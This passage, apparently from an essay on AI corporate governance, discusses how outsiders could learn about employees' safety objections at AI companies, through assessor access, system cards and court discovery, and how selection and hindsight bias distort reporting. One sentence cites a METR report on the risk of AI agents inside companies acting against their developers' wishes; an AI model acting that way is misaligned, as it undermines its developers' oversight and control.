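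Outside assessors could check the company's figures. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how they monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was about the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes, so it is a precedent only for access. But a company that can show METR its models' unedited reasoning could presumably also show an assessor a log of employees' objections, with the names removed.

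System cards could also record some of the dissent by stating how many safety reviewers wanted to delay the launch, what worried them and why leaders went ahead. The public would then hear about overrides that ended harmlessly as well as those that came out after an accident. Reviewers might soften their objections if they knew the public would read them, so it would be better to publish the reasons without naming the reviewers.

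Court discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, can produce records a company would never volunteer. Lawyers could ask for every safety objection a team made in a given year, including those managers accepted without argument. If they found 20 refusals and the press had already reported two of them, the chance of a refusal becoming public would be about 10% for that team and year. The same calculation for accommodations would give the other number missing from the invented example.

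Lawyers on each side of a lawsuit look for messages that help their client, and rarely for a representative sample. Discovery also covers only companies that have been sued, and judges may keep trade secrets and personnel files sealed.

### Distortions within a single case

Even a well-known dispute can be reported in a distorted way. People who lost an argument have more reason to describe it to a reporter than people who thought the decision was fair. When six anonymous sources say that leaders starved their team of resources, they may all be right, but they may also be friends who settled on one version after many conversations. The reporting on Bard was better than most in this respect because it included employees on both sides.

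Knowing the outcome makes this worse. Widder and colleagues warn that their respondents may have been affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. After an accident, an employee may remember a vague doubt as a clear warning, while the manager who dismissed it may still remember it as vague. Messages written before the accident, like those of the two OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring, are the best way to correct for this.

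The public also hears mainly about refusals that are followed by harm. Suppose employees ask leaders to call the police about 50 chatbot users, leaders refuse in 40 cases, and one of those 40 users later attacks someone. Newspapers report that case, in which the employees were right. They probably never report the other 39, though many of those users may have been harmless and leaders may have been right not to call the police. The Tumbler Ridge case is strong evidence that OpenAI made a terrible mistake about one account, but much weaker evidence that its leaders usually judge such cases worse than its employees do.

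Companies usually refuse to discuss why an employee left. This silence can protect a company from having to defend an accusation it invented, but it also means that when an employee did something seriously wrong, the public hears only their denial. The public can't tell which has happened, and OpenAI's remaining employees couldn't either after the dismissals of October 2026.

A dismissed employee can make a company's silence about the dismissal more informative by giving it written permission to release its reasons and evidence. The company might still need to protect a colleague who complained or a secret that leaked, but it could no longer cite the employee's privacy.
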